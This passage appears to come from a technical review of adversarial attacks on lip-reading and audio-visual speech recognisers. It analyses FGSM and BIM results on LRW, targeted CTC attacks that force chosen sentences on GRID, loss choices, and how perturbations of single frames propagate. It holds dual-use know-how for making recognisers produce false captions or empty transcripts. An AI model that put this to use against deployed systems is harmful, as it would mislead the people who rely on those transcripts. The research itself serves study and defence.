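Ma and colleagues' model takes in sound and video, and they perturbed both. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, write out FGSM for two inputs, a soundtrack x_a and a picture x_v, each with its own budget:

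$$\delta_a = \varepsilon_a\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x_a}J\big(f(x_a,x_v),y\big) \qquad \delta_v = \varepsilon_v\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x_v}J\big(f(x_a,x_v),y\big)$$

Both gradients are computed from the unaltered audio and video, so the change to the video is the same whatever the audio budget. With BIM, this is true only of the first step, because each stream's later gradients depend on the changes already made to the other stream.

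The demonstration page for *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* lists the LRW examples by the largest change allowed, which is 256, 512 or 1,024 for audio and 4, 8 or 16 for video. If the audio figures are 16-bit sample values, which run from −32,768 to 32,767, these limits are 0.8% to 3.1% of the maximum amplitude.

Ma and colleagues list video budgets of 4, 8 and 16 but describe them as changes of 1, 2 and 4 in pixel value. The largest budget could therefore mean a change of 4 levels, which is 1.6% of the brightness range, or 16 levels, which is 6.3%, so anyone comparing this attack with others could be wrong by a factor of four. If the smaller figures are right, the lowest budget is the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit video file can store.

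Across the budget combinations, FGSM left accuracy between 10.40% and 38.27%, and BIM left it between 0.00% and 0.07%. The paper's text gives 7% for BIM where the table has 0.07%. The table is probably right, since its other BIM entries are also close to zero.

BIM reduced the model's accuracy to below the 0.2% expected from guessing at random among 500 words. The perturbation pushed the model away from the correct word, since merely degrading the picture and sound would be unlikely to bring accuracy below chance.

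These attacks were untargeted, and accuracy doesn't show how wrong the new words were. *Pushing the boundaries of audiovisual word recognition using Residual Networks and LSTMs* (2018) points out that LRW contains pairs such as "million" and "billion" or "Russia" and "Russian". Turning "Russia" into "Russian" counts as a success, as does turning it into "sunshine". In a news caption, "Russian" for "Russia" would hardly matter, but "billion" for "million" would be a serious error that few readers would notice.

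### How much of the damage came from the video

Every combination in Ma and colleagues' LRW table perturbs both audio and video, so the effect of the video perturbation alone can't be isolated, but the effects of the two budgets can be compared. With FGSM, raising the video budget fourfold lowered the model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while raising the audio budget fourfold lowered it by about 22. These drops add up to nearly the full 28-point gap between the highest and lowest FGSM results, so the two perturbations apparently did little to reinforce each other over this range.

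FGSM cut accuracy from 97.20% to at most 38.27% at every combination of budgets, a fall of at least 58.9 points. The table doesn't show how much of that fall came from the audio and how much from the video, so a fifth of it can't be attributed to the video. Changing the video by one grey level may already have most of the effect that a single-step attack on the video can have. In that case, allowing three more levels would add little even if the video mattered a lot.

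Independent evidence suggests that sound matters more than video. Jain and Harte found that adding video to clean LRS3 audio barely changed Llama-AVSR's word error rate, which was 0.79% with video and 0.74% without. On GRID, AV-HuBERT's rate was 42.98% with video and 42.42% without. Models that gain so little from video might seem hard to attack through it.

Tian and Xu's results suggest the opposite. They attacked the sound alone, the picture alone and both together, using MIT-MUSIC, which covers 11 musical instruments, and Kinetics-Sounds, which covers 27 human activities. Their model recognises events from a soundtrack and a single video frame, so the experiments don't test lip reading or how an attack divides its changes among frames. The table gives the percentage of clips the model still identified correctly. PGD, or projected gradient descent, is an iterative version of FGSM closely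 related to BIM.

| Dataset and attack | Unaltered | Sound altered | Picture altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC, FGSM | 88.46 | 50.00 | 25.00 | 15.38 |
| MIT-MUSIC, PGD | 88.46 | 13.46 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, FGSM | 72.42 | 33.38 | 15.08 | 8.18 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, PGD | 72.42 | 6.22 | 1.90 | 0.77 |

In these tests, attacking the picture did more damage than attacking the sound, and the picture was also more informative. On MIT-MUSIC, a separate model that used only the picture got 81.73% right, against 59.62% for one that used only the sound. In speech recognition, the sound is more informative, which fits the larger effect of the audio budget on LRW.

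But altering the video did more harm than removing it would have. With clean audio and video altered by FGSM, the joint model got 25.00% right, far below the audio-only model's 59.62%. A joint model has no way to identify which input is unreliable, and video that strongly favours the wrong answer can outweigh good audio. The same could happen in a speech recogniser that normally gains almost nothing from video. So although the audio perturbation probably did more of the damage on LRW, perturbing the video alone might still have done a lot. One more set of runs with the audio budget at zero would test this.

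### Comparing the results with the norm analysis

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the L2 norm of the FGSM video perturbation almost exactly doubles each time the budget doubles (0.87, 1.73 and 3.46), so few pixels can have been clipped at black or white.

BIM behaves differently. At the largest budget its video perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.66, against 3.46 for FGSM, which makes the ratio of their energies

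$$\left(\frac{1.66}{3.46}\right)^2 \approx 0.23$$

BIM's perturbation had about 23% of the energy of FGSM's. If FGSM moved every pixel by 4 levels, the root-mean-square change under BIM was about 1.9. The norm of BIM's perturbation was slightly smaller than that of FGSM's at the middle budget, yet BIM left the model with almost no correct answers. The direction of the perturbation evidently matters much more than its size, although BIM was also improving its audio perturbation at the same time.

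The energy may be lower because the gradient changes sign between steps, as in the pixel example, so many pixels move back towards their original values. Another possible reason is that the attack took too few steps for most pixels to reach the limit. For instance, ten steps of 0.2 can't move a pixel by more than 2.

A single L2 figure for the whole clip also can't show where the remaining energy lies. If the gradient keeps the same sign during the target word and fluctuates elsewhere, BIM would concentrate its changes on that word, even though its budget is the same for every frame. LRW gives the start and end of each target word, so a researcher could check this by summing the squared changes inside and outside the word separately.

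### Attacking the video alone

Anup Kumar Gupta, Puneet Gupta and Esa Rahtu (2022) attacked lip-reading models that use only video. Their method, FATALRead, targets word recognition on LRW, and they describe it as the first successful attack on lip readers for that task. Ma and colleagues had earlier attacked a word recognition model, but it was audio-visual.

The three say lip readers should be hard to attack because the models use information across time and take a smaller image region as input than models for other video tasks. The second reason fits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' square-root rule for input size. A colour clip with frames of 224 by 224 pixels has 12 times as many values as a grey LRW clip of the same length at 112 by 112. By that rule, the same change per pixel would have about 3.5 times the effect on the colour clip.

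In practice, the smaller region gave little protection. In *Fellowship CV Anup Kumar Gupta*, Gupta reports a 100% success rate for the attack on lip readers, and over 99% against popular defences. According to the same CV, DARE (Mishra, Gupta and Gupta, 2021), a later attack on audio-visual models, had a 100% success rate while also fooling a detector.

The CV gives no perturbation budget for any of these rates, so they are hard to use. An attacker who can change pixels without limit can paint over the mouth and succeed every time. Still, the LRW results suggest that a white-box iterative attack would succeed nearly 100% of the time, since BIM did so at every budget Ma and colleagues tried.

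### Logits and probabilities

FATALRead's main technical finding is that the attack succeeds more often when its loss uses logits instead of probabilities. Logits are the raw scores z_k that the network gives to each word k. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for the correct word y. In terms of the logits it is

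$$J = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k\neq y)$$

When the network assigns the right word a probability of 99.9%, the derivative for that word is −0.001, and the derivatives for the other 499 words add up to only 0.001. At a probability of 50%, the derivative for the right word would be −0.5, which is 500 times as large. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient would therefore barely change the clips that the model recognizes correctly with high confidence.

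FGSM and BIM discard the size of the gradient, however, so it isn't obvious why they should have this problem. Passing the derivatives back to the pixels gives

$$\nabla_x J = (1-p_y)\Big(\sum_{k\neq y} q_k\nabla_x z_k \;-\; \nabla_x z_y\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_y}$$

The factor 1 − p_y is positive and the same for every pixel, so taking the sign removes it. The gradients of all losses that depend only on p_y and always rise as p_y falls differ only by such a factor, so −p_y, −log p_y and log(1 − p_y) give a sign-based attack the same first step.

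Logits could still help in at least three ways. One involves rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, and the term that lowers the correct word's score becomes zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at about 99.98%. Neither format has the problem at 99.9%, so rounding can matter only for the clips that the model classifies with the highest confidence.

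A loss that uses logits can also point in a different direction. One common choice subtracts the correct word's logit from that of its strongest rival. Suppose "million" is correct, "billion" has 80% of the remaining probability, and all other words share the rest. Brightening one particular pixel by a level raises the logit for "million" by 0.5, for "billion" by 0.2 and for the other words by 2.0. The bracket in the formula is then

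$$0.8\times0.2 + 0.2\times2.0 - 0.5 = 0.06$$

so cross-entropy brightens the pixel. The difference between the two leading logits changes by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the logit loss darkens it. The second attack puts all its effort into overtaking "million" with "billion", which is often the shortest way to an error.

The last possibility is specific to sequences. The 2017 word classifier sums a separate loss for each time step. If an attacker does the same, each step's gradient has its own factor 1 − p_y, and these factors don't cancel. A step at 99.9% confidence gets 1/500 of the weight of one at 50%, so the least certain steps determine the sign of the gradient at almost every pixel. The confident steps may then continue to support the correct word. Using logits instead would give all the steps comparable weight.

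A researcher could test which explanation is right by running the attack with each loss at one fixed budget and sorting the clips by the model's original confidence. If rounding were responsible, the advantage of logits would appear only among the most confident clips and would disappear in higher-precision arithmetic.

### Newer attacks on sound and video

The word-level attacks on lip readers are several years old, and newer work on audio-visual attacks has mostly concerned other tasks. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) introduces two attacks and tests them on Kinetics-Sounds. One exploits the similarity between consecutive stretches of a clip, and the other makes sound and picture disagree. The first would probably work less well on speech, because a word's consonants and vowels each last a fraction of a second and differ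 from one another, whereas one second of tap dancing looks much like the next. The second seems easier to apply to speech, because an audio-visual speech recogniser also depends on sound and picture matching.

*SoundBreak* (2026) attacks models that combine sound, video and text by changing only the sound, and succeeds up to 96% of the time. Its perturbations transferred poorly between models with different designs. The speech recognisers it tested were affected mainly by the amount of distortion, and much less by how the attack aimed it. On LRW, by contrast, BIM did far more harm than FGSM with a smaller change to the video. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) also describes attacks through sound, including voice commands hidden in music.

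### From the crop back to the video

White-box attacks can prove that a model is fragile but not that it is safe. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, more than a third of the clips withstood the mildest FGSM attacks, but almost none withstood BIM with the same budgets and the same knowledge of the model. The accuracy left by any one attack is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy the model can guarantee, since a stronger attack could lower it further.

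An attacker who can edit only the original video also needs the change to survive the cropping software, which can be hard when the software resizes the mouth region. If the mouth fills 56 by 56 pixels of the original and the software enlarges it to 112 by 112, the attacker controls 3,136 pixels per frame, while the network receives 12,544. The attacker therefore cannot produce most perturbations of the crop exactly.

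An attacker with full knowledge of the system can get around much of this preprocessing. Cropping and resizing are linear operations once the crop's position is fixed, so the attacker can backpropagate the gradient through them and alter the pixels of the original video directly. The landmark detector is harder to get around because the altered pixels can move its estimate of a lip corner. The crop then shifts, and the perturbation no longer lines up with the pixels for which the attacker computed it.

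## Experiments on sentence transcription

A word classifier selects from a fixed list, but a sentence model outputs text, so an attacker can target a whole false sentence. Ma and colleagues tried this on GRID in their 2019 paper, again altering sound and video together. The model produced exactly the target sentence 2% to 77% of the time, depending on the budgets. How such an attack works also depends on the model's loss. Under connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the loss LipNet uses, adding a letter to the text can be much easier than removing one.

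### How CTC turns frames into text

At each time step, LipNet gives a probability to each of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, the space and a "blank", which adds no character to the text. A GRID clip has 75 steps, so choosing one symbol per step gives a string of 75 symbols, called an alignment. The software turns this into text by merging adjacent repeats of a symbol and then deleting the blanks. In an example from *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which uses a dash for the blank, "aab––b" becomes "abb". Without the blanks, the two b's would have merged.

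The probability of an alignment π is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of a text z is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it:

$$P(z\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\,\to\, z}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(\pi_t)\qquad\qquad J_{\mathrm{CTC}}=-\log P(z\mid x)$$

Assael and colleagues show that with three time steps, five alignments give the word "am": "aam", "amm", "–am", "a–m" and "am–". For "Set blue by A four please", which has 25 characters including spaces, there are about 10²⁹ alignments of 75 steps. A standard algorithm adds up the probabilities of all these alignments without listing them.

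Greedy decoding selects a text by taking the most probable symbol at every step and reducing the resulting sequence. Beam search keeps many partial texts and adds up the probabilities of the alignments that produce each one, so it usually comes closer to the most probable text.

### Adding a letter and removing one

Suppose a clip has two time steps and the only symbols are "a" and the blank. Three alignments ("aa", "a–" and "–a") give the text "a", and only one ("––") gives an empty text. If "a" has probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second, then

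$$P(\text{"a"})=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

| "a" at step 1 | "a" at step 2 | Text is "a" | Text is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

An attacker who controls only the first step can make "a" as probable as they like, but removing it is harder because the second step still supports the letter. Even if the attacker eliminates "a" from the first step, the probability of the empty text can't exceed 0.60. To reach 0.94, the attacker has to suppress "a" at both steps. A probability of 0.60 would be enough to change the output here, but only because the support for "a" was weak to begin with. If "a" had a probability of 0.90 at each step, eliminating it at one would still leave it at 0.90 in the text.

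So a single time step can insert a character, but deleting a well-supported character requires weakening every step that supports it. Doubled letters are an exception, because turning "red" into "reed" takes a second "e" and a blank to separate it from the first.

What an attacker must change also depends on the decoder. In the first row of the table, greedy decoding picks the blank at both steps and outputs nothing, even though "a" is the more probable text. The attacker therefore has no letter to delete, but can insert one by raising the probability of "a" at either step from 0.40 to just over 0.50.

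The gradients show how an attack would divide its effort. Let u_t be the raw score for "a" at step t, relative to the blank. When the target is "a", the derivatives of the CTC loss are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u_1}=-\frac{p_1(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{P(\text{"a"})}\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial J}{\partial u_2}=-\frac{p_2(1-p_2)(1-p_1)}{P(\text{"a"})}$$

The ratio between the two derivatives is p₁/p₂. When the target is the empty text, the derivatives are p₁ and p₂, so the ratio is the same. Both attacks therefore push harder on the step where "a" is already more probable. In an insertion, this widens the gap between the two probabilities, and most of the change ends up at one step. In a deletion, the gap narrows, so the change is spread more evenly across both steps.

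These are steps in the model's output, and each depends on many video frames. LipNet's three layers of filters each cover three frames, so each step draws on seven frames even before the recurrent layers. The example therefore doesn't prove that altering the pixels of one frame can insert a letter. It does suggest that a sparse L2,1 attack would be better at inserting short words than at deleting long ones. Running the same attack with both kinds of target could test this.

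### Aiming for a chosen sentence

The targeted attack on GRID comes from work on sound. Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that uses CTC, by changing the recording directly. They solved

$$\min_{\delta}\;\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,J_{\mathrm{CTC}}\big(f(x+\delta),z\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\tau$$

where z is the chosen sentence and c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a probable target. The procedure runs as follows:

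1. Start with a generous limit τ and follow the gradient until the recogniser outputs z.
2. Lower τ and continue from the current perturbation.
3. Repeat until no further solution appears, and keep the last one that worked.

The shrinking limit is a practical fix for an optimiser's tendency to oscillate when it minimises the largest change directly, since only the largest value counts at each step.

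Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and gave each of them ten wrong transcriptions as targets. They counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly, and every attack succeeded. On average, the loudest point of the perturbation was 31 decibels below the loudest point of the recording, or about 2.8% of its amplitude. Each extra character in the target required a perturbation roughly 0.1 decibels louder. GRID sentences run from 20 to 31 characters, so if the same relationship held, the longest target would need a perturbation only about 13% larger in amplitude than the shortest.

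CTC loss is a wasteful guide for an attack, however. If the target is "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX", the loss continues to reward making the "A" more certain. Carlini and Wagner's second version fixes an alignment that already works, and at each step penalises only the amount by which a rival symbol still beats the target's:

$$\ell_t=\max\Big(\max_{k\neq\pi_t}p_t(k)-p_t(\pi_t),\;0\Big)$$

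(The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which would penalise the symbols that are already right.) Each step also gets its own constant c, so that one character that is hard to produce doesn't force a larger change everywhere. The average perturbation fell to 38 decibels below the recording, less than half the previous amplitude. However, these examples were guaranteed to work only against greedy decoding. Beam search often gave a text that was closer to the target than to the original but partly wrong.

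The attack can also aim for an empty transcript, which someone hiding a conversation from lip-reading software would want. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe recordings of speech as silence. By the logic of the two-step example, this should be one of the harder targets for a sparse attack, because the attack has to remove every character from the transcript.

### The attack on GRID sentences

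Ma and colleagues adapted this method to an audio-visual model, with separate limits for sound and video. They used ten GRID sentences as targets, with 300 examples for each, and ran up to 800 iterations.

They counted an attack as an exact success if the model output the target sentence with no errors, and as a partial success if the word error rate measured against the target was below 50%. Across six combinations of budgets, the exact success rate ranged from 2% to 77% and the partial success rate from 42% to 100%. They state that partial attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time "in most cases", but this was true of three of the six combinations.

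The paper defines the 50% threshold as "less than 50%" in one place and "up to 50%" in another. The difference matters because a GRID sentence has six words, so a score of exactly 50% is possible. The first definition requires the model to produce at least four of the target's words, and the second requires at least three. GRID's grammar contains 712 sentences that share at least four words with a given target, and 5,194 that share at least three. A sentence picked at random would therefore pass 1.1% of the time under the strict definition and 8.1% under the loose one. Both figures are far below 42%, so the attack was clearly steering the output even at its weakest.

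Exact success looks much harder than partial success, but most of the gap could come from the number of words. Suppose the attack gets each word of the target right with the same probability, independently of the others:

| | All six words right | At least four right |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rates reported | 2% | 42% |
| Calculated, 52% chance per word | 2% | 38% |
| Highest rates reported | 77% | 100% |
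| Calculated, 95.7% chance per word | 77% | 99.9% |

The calculated rates are close to the reported ones. The assumption is crude, since it should be harder to force the model to output a chosen letter, which has 24 alternatives, than a chosen colour, which has three. Still, the difficulty of controlling each word can explain the results without any added difficulty in controlling a whole sentence.

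The video budget also mattered. With the tightest audio budget, doubling the video budget raised partial success from 42% to 67%. In the LRW experiments, a fourfold increase had lowered accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. One likely reason is that almost any change to the input was enough to make the LRW model wrong, while a targeted attack must change the input enough to produce particular words. When the audio can barely be changed, more of that change has to come from the video. With looser audio budgets, partial success was already close to its maximum, so a larger video budget could raise it less.

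Exact success has more room to rise than partial success, but at small budgets it should rise slowly as the attack improves. In the word-by-word calculation, partial success rises from 42% to 67% when the chance of hitting each word rises from 54% to 66%. Exact success would then rise from about 2% to 8%, a gain of 6 points compared with 25 for partial success. This improvement would matter a good deal to someone falsifying captions, who may need only a few wrong words, but rather little to someone attacking a lip password.

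The attacks on GRID models ran under tighter constraints than those on DeepSpeech, so their lower success rates don't show that GRID models resist attack better. Carlini and Wagner allowed 5,000 iterations and began with a limit loose enough for every attack to succeed. Some of their perturbations were only 15 decibels quieter than the recording, or nearly 18% of its amplitude. Ma and colleagues stopped after 800 iterations and began with small, fixed limits. Some of their failed attacks might have succeeded with more iterations.

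Two other details limit the conclusions that the results support. Ma and colleagues don't state which decoder they used, and a perturbation tuned to a greedy decoder may fail against beam search. The perturbation sizes they report are inconsistent. For an audio budget of 512 and a video budget of 4, one table gives an L2 norm of 0.82, while another implies an average of about 1.80.

### LipNet, which has no sound

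The GRID success rates, like the LRW results, don't separate the effect of the video from that of the sound. LipNet takes only video, so attacking it isolates the video's effect better. Jethanandani and Tang attacked it in *Adversarial Attacks Against LipNet*, presented at IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020). Theirs is one of the few papers to attack a lip reader that transcribes whole sentences from video alone.

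Assael and colleagues' analysis of LipNet suggests where in the clip such an attack would work. They computed which pixels most affected the model's chosen symbols for the words "please" and "lay" from one speaker. In "please", the response was strong while the lips pressed together and parted for the "p" and "l". It dropped considerably during the long vowel, when the mouth barely moved, and rose again as the jaw closed for the final "z" sound. An L2 attack would probably put more of its change into the frames with movement, whereas FGSM would alter the vowel frames just as much. This evidence is indirect because Assael and colleagues used guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, and because an attacker aiming for a different sentence would follow the gradient of a different loss.

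The same analysis suggests that targets that look similar to the original sentence on the lips are easier to reach. Almost all of LipNet's mistakes on ordinary video confused sounds with the same mouth shape, so in "place red at B two now" an attacker could probably change "B" to "P" with a much smaller perturbation than "O" would need. An average success rate over many targets can hide this difference, so a study that chose mostly similar-looking targets would make the attack seem stronger than it is.

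Reports of a perturbation budget for LipNet also need to give its units, because the software rescales each colour channel. It subtracts the channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, which is 0.1138 for red and 0.0917 for blue on a scale of 0 to 1. If an attacker sets a single limit after this step, the three colours get slightly different budgets. For example, a limit of 0.1 allows a change of about 2.9 grey levels in red but only 2.3 in blue.

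CTC also limits the length of the false text. The model can't output more characters than it has time steps, and each doubled letter needs an extra step for the blank. "Place green at C three soon" has 27 characters and three doubled letters, so it needs at least 30 of the 75 steps. Targets longer than GRID allows would begin to run out of steps. Assael and colleagues considered 25 outputs per second too few for CTC even with ordinary speech, so in their first version they stretched the sequence in time before the recurrent layer. The later version went back to one output per frame. DeepSpeech has 50 outputs per second. Carlini and Wagner managed to fill every one of them with a character, but the average perturbation rose to 18 decibels below the recording.

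### Does the small grammar help the attacker?

GRID has 64,000 possible sentences, so specifying one takes about 16 bits of information. Four of the six words have only four options each. To change "red" to "blue", an attacker has to make the model score "blue" above the other three colours, and the model has already learned that a colour belongs in that position. An everyday sentence would have far more alternatives for every word.

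A language model in the decoder could add to this advantage. LipNet uses beam search with a language model that scores each character based on the ones before it. Removing this model raised the error rate on unaltered clips by about a sixth for familiar speakers (to 5.6%) and about a fifth for new ones (to 13.6%). If the model was trained on GRID-like text, it would also favour a false GRID sentence over a garbled mixture of the true sentence and the target. For example, if a perturbation produces most of the letters of "green", the decoder may supply the rest.

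However, LipNet's small vocabulary may make it harder to attack. Its training set for unfamiliar speakers had 28,775 videos, so if the words were evenly spread, it contained about 7,200 examples of each colour and 1,150 of each letter. Few words in a natural corpus have so many examples from so few speakers. With that much training on 51 words, the model may separate them by wide margins, which take larger perturbations to cross.

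Attacks on audio speech recognition suggest that a small grammar isn't necessary. Carlini and Wagner's targets came from everyday sentences, and *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also reported a 100% success rate with arbitrary full-sentence targets. Its perturbations were hard for people to hear because they were placed where louder sounds would mask them. It is an open question whether silent video gives an attacker as much to work with.

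One experiment would test whether a target sentence's grammar, apart from its words, affects how often an attack succeeds. A researcher could attack a GRID model with "set blue by A four please" as the target, then with the same six words in reverse order, at the same budget. If the attack succeeded much less often with the reversed sentence, the grammar of the original sentence would be making the attack easier.

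### Lip readers with a large vocabulary

General searches of the literature turned up no attack on an open-vocabulary lip reader, or on one that uses a large language model to write the text. These are the systems people would use for captioning. The design in *Sub-word Level Lip Reading With Visual Attention* shows what an attacker would have to deal with.

That model has no CTC loss. Its decoder writes a sentence one word-piece at a time, and each piece depends on the video and on the pieces already written. The probability of a target sentence is a product:

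$$P(z\mid x)=\prod_{k}p\big(z_k\mid x,\,z_1,\dots,z_{k-1}\big)$$

An attacker can compute the gradient of this in one pass by feeding the decoder the target's earlier pieces, as in training. In normal use, however, the decoder receives its own earlier output, so if the attack fails on the first word, the model predicts the second from a beginning the attacker didn't plan for. A failed letter in LipNet doesn't affect later ones this way, because its outputs at different steps depend on one another only through the video. The decoder's dependence on its earlier output can also help the attacker, since a weak perturbation may be enough to get "Monday" once the decoder has produced "the meeting is cancelled until".

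*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) attacked a similar decoder by altering sound. It computed perturbations for a fixed window of the output text, then slid the window along the sentence to distribute the changes better. The word error rate reached 90%, compared with 18.3% for ordinary speech. Because this rate counts any error, it is little evidence that the attack can produce a chosen sentence.

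The lip reader in *Sub-word Level Lip Reading With Visual Attention* decodes every clip twice, once as filmed and once mirrored left to right. It can then pass the candidate sentences from both runs to a separate language model and pick the one with the highest combined score:

$$\alpha\log P(s\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\log P_{\mathrm{LM}}(s)$$

A perturbation computed only for the original orientation may fail in the mirrored run, which would leave the true sentence among the candidates. An attacker who knows about the mirrored run can target both runs by adding their losses together, but this makes the optimization problem harder.

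The language model is a bigger obstacle for implausible targets. Suppose α is 0.7 and the language model's log-probability for the true sentence is 10 higher than for the false one. The false sentence then needs a lead of more than

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 10\approx 4.3$$

in log-probability from the video, which means that the lip reader has to consider it over 70 times as likely as the truth. If the attacker only wants to change "the train leaves at five" to "the train leaves at nine", the language model rates both about equally and the lead can be close to zero.

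## Frame-masking experiments: how far a change in one frame reaches

Nearly all frame-masking experiments test attacks on action recognition models, and none appears to test one on a lip-reading model. In the best-known experiment, Wei and colleagues altered one frame out of 40 and changed the label of 59.7% of clips. Either the altered frame had a large direct effect on the final label, or the change affected what the model computed at the other 39 frames. Only the second effect is called propagation, and it is impossible in some architectures.

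### What each architecture allows

Take again the attacker who changes only frame 10 of a 29-frame clip. The time steps at which the model's internal values can change depend on how it combines frames:

| How the model combines frames | Time steps that can change |
|---|---|
| Average pooling of separately processed frames | 10 |
| One temporal convolution, five frames wide | 8 to 12 |
| Forward recurrent network | 10 to 29 |
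| Bidirectional recurrent network | 1 to 29 |
| Self-attention | 1 to 29 |

With average pooling, frame 10 still contributes 1/29 of the final average. Stacked convolutions reach further than a single convolution. Four layers of three-frame filters, which combine frames spaced 1, 2, 4 and 8 apart in successive layers, reach 15 frames in each direction, so a change to the middle frame can affect all 29 steps.

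In a recurrent network, the effect has to pass through every step in between. If each step keeps a fraction r of it, then r^k remains after k frames. An effect kept at 0.9 per frame is still at 35% after ten frames, while one kept at 0.5 is down to 0.1%. In an LSTM, this fraction corresponds to a quantity called the forget gate, f. The network's memory c changes at each step according to

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t$$

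where the last term is new information from the current frame. The forget gate, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies whatever disturbance the old memory contains. A gate that stays at 0.9 for ten frames therefore leaves 35% of it. This is only the direct path, since a disturbance can also change the later gates and so grow or shrink faster than the formula suggests.

With self-attention, step 29 draws on step 10 directly instead of through the steps between them, with a weight that depends on the content of both. Distance therefore weakens the effect of a changed frame only if the network has learned to give nearby frames more weight.

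### One frame out of forty

Wei and colleagues used UCF101, which has 13,320 clips of 101 activities, such as sports and playing instruments. In their model, a convolutional network processes each frame separately and a recurrent network carries information forward. According to the published version of the paper, the average of the 40 per-frame outputs gives the label. Wei and colleagues restricted the attack to the first few frames and minimised the L2,1-penalised objective. The last column below is their average perturbation multiplied by the number of altered frames.

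| Frames altered | Fooling rate | Mean absolute perturbation | Average × frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.0698 | 2.79 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.6145 | 4.92 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.0504 | 4.20 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.9319 | 1.93 |

The paper defines mean absolute perturbation as an average over pixels but doesn't specify whether unaltered frames count. If they did, the single altered frame would have changed by an average of 40 × 1.93, or about 77 grey levels out of 255. That would be obvious noise, yet Wei and colleagues describe the frame as looking the same as the original, so the average almost certainly covers only the altered frames.

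On this reading, going from 40 altered frames to one made the change in each altered frame about 28 times as large but reduced the total change over the clip by about 30%. The attack penalized the size of the change but set no fixed limit on it, so these fooling rates don't show how often a one-frame attack would succeed under any particular limit. An attacker willing to make a more visible change to the frame might well achieve a fooling rate above 59.7%.

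The one-frame result is good evidence of propagation because the model averages its outputs. If it averages probabilities and nothing passes between frames, altering one frame out of 40 can move the average probability of any label by at most 2.5 percentage points. That would change the label only when the two leading labels were almost tied, which is unlikely to be true of 60% of correctly classified clips. (If the model averages raw scores instead, there is no such cap, and a single extreme frame could outweigh the rest.)

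Wei and colleagues also plotted the model's label for each frame of four clips in which they had altered only the first eight frames. The model mislabelled the remaining 32 frames too, although they were identical to the originals. Since the convolutional network processes each frame separately, only the recurrent network could have carried the error into the later frames.

In one of these clips, the error lasted for 28 clean frames before the correct label returned for the last four. An effect that kept 90% of its strength from each frame to the next would have shrunk to 5% by then, so either the network retained more than that or a weak effect was enough to keep the label wrong. Wei and colleagues conclude that perturbations "cannot propagate forever". But four clips chosen as illustrations can't establish how far the effect typically reaches. The published version adds only four more,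 with randomly placed altered frames, and the attack succeeded on those too.

### Why the change collects at the start of the clip

When the attack could alter all 40 frames, the perturbation shrank as the clip went on. In a clip of a crawling baby that the model mistook for basketball, the perturbation was close to zero for the last 20 frames. With the L2 penalty, it also shrank, but not to zero.

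A forward recurrent network gives the attacker a reason to start early, because a change in frame t can affect every output from t to 40. If each step keeps a fraction r of the effect and the frames are otherwise equally important, the total over those outputs is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{40-t} r^k=\frac{1-r^{\,41-t}}{1-r}$$

With r = 0.9, this comes to 9.9 for frame 1, 8.9 for frame 20 and 1 for frame 40. The value for frame 20 is about 90% of that for frame 1, which fits the milder decline under L2. The L2,1 penalty favours the frames with the largest gradients much more strongly than L2 does, so even a 10% difference could leave the second half almost clean.

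The L2 penalty did better in a second experiment, designed to save computing time. Wei and colleagues cut out the first N frames, computed a perturbation for them alone, and put them back in front of the clean remainder. They tried N = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40. One optimisation step took 2.85 seconds for all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds for one.

Their explanation is that L2,1 leaves some of the N frames clean, which weakens propagation to the rest. Suppose the attacker may alter the first 20 frames and L2,1 puts nearly all of the change into the first five. The effect must then cross 16 steps to reach frame 21, and if 90% survives each step, only 19% arrives. With L2, frame 20 also changes, and 90% of that frame's effect reaches frame 21. A sparse attack on a forward network should therefore probably spread its altered frames through the clip instead of bunching them at the start. At N = 1 the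 two penalties are identical, so neither has an advantage.

### LSTM, GRU, plain recurrent and pooling models

For their remaining tests, Wei and colleagues altered the first 20 of 40 frames with the L2 penalty. They computed perturbations on four models and tried each perturbation on all four. One of the four, the pooling model, has the same design but no recurrent layer.

| Model attacked | Perturbation from plain recurrent | From LSTM | From GRU | From pooling |
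|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 95.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| LSTM | 95.2% | 100% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
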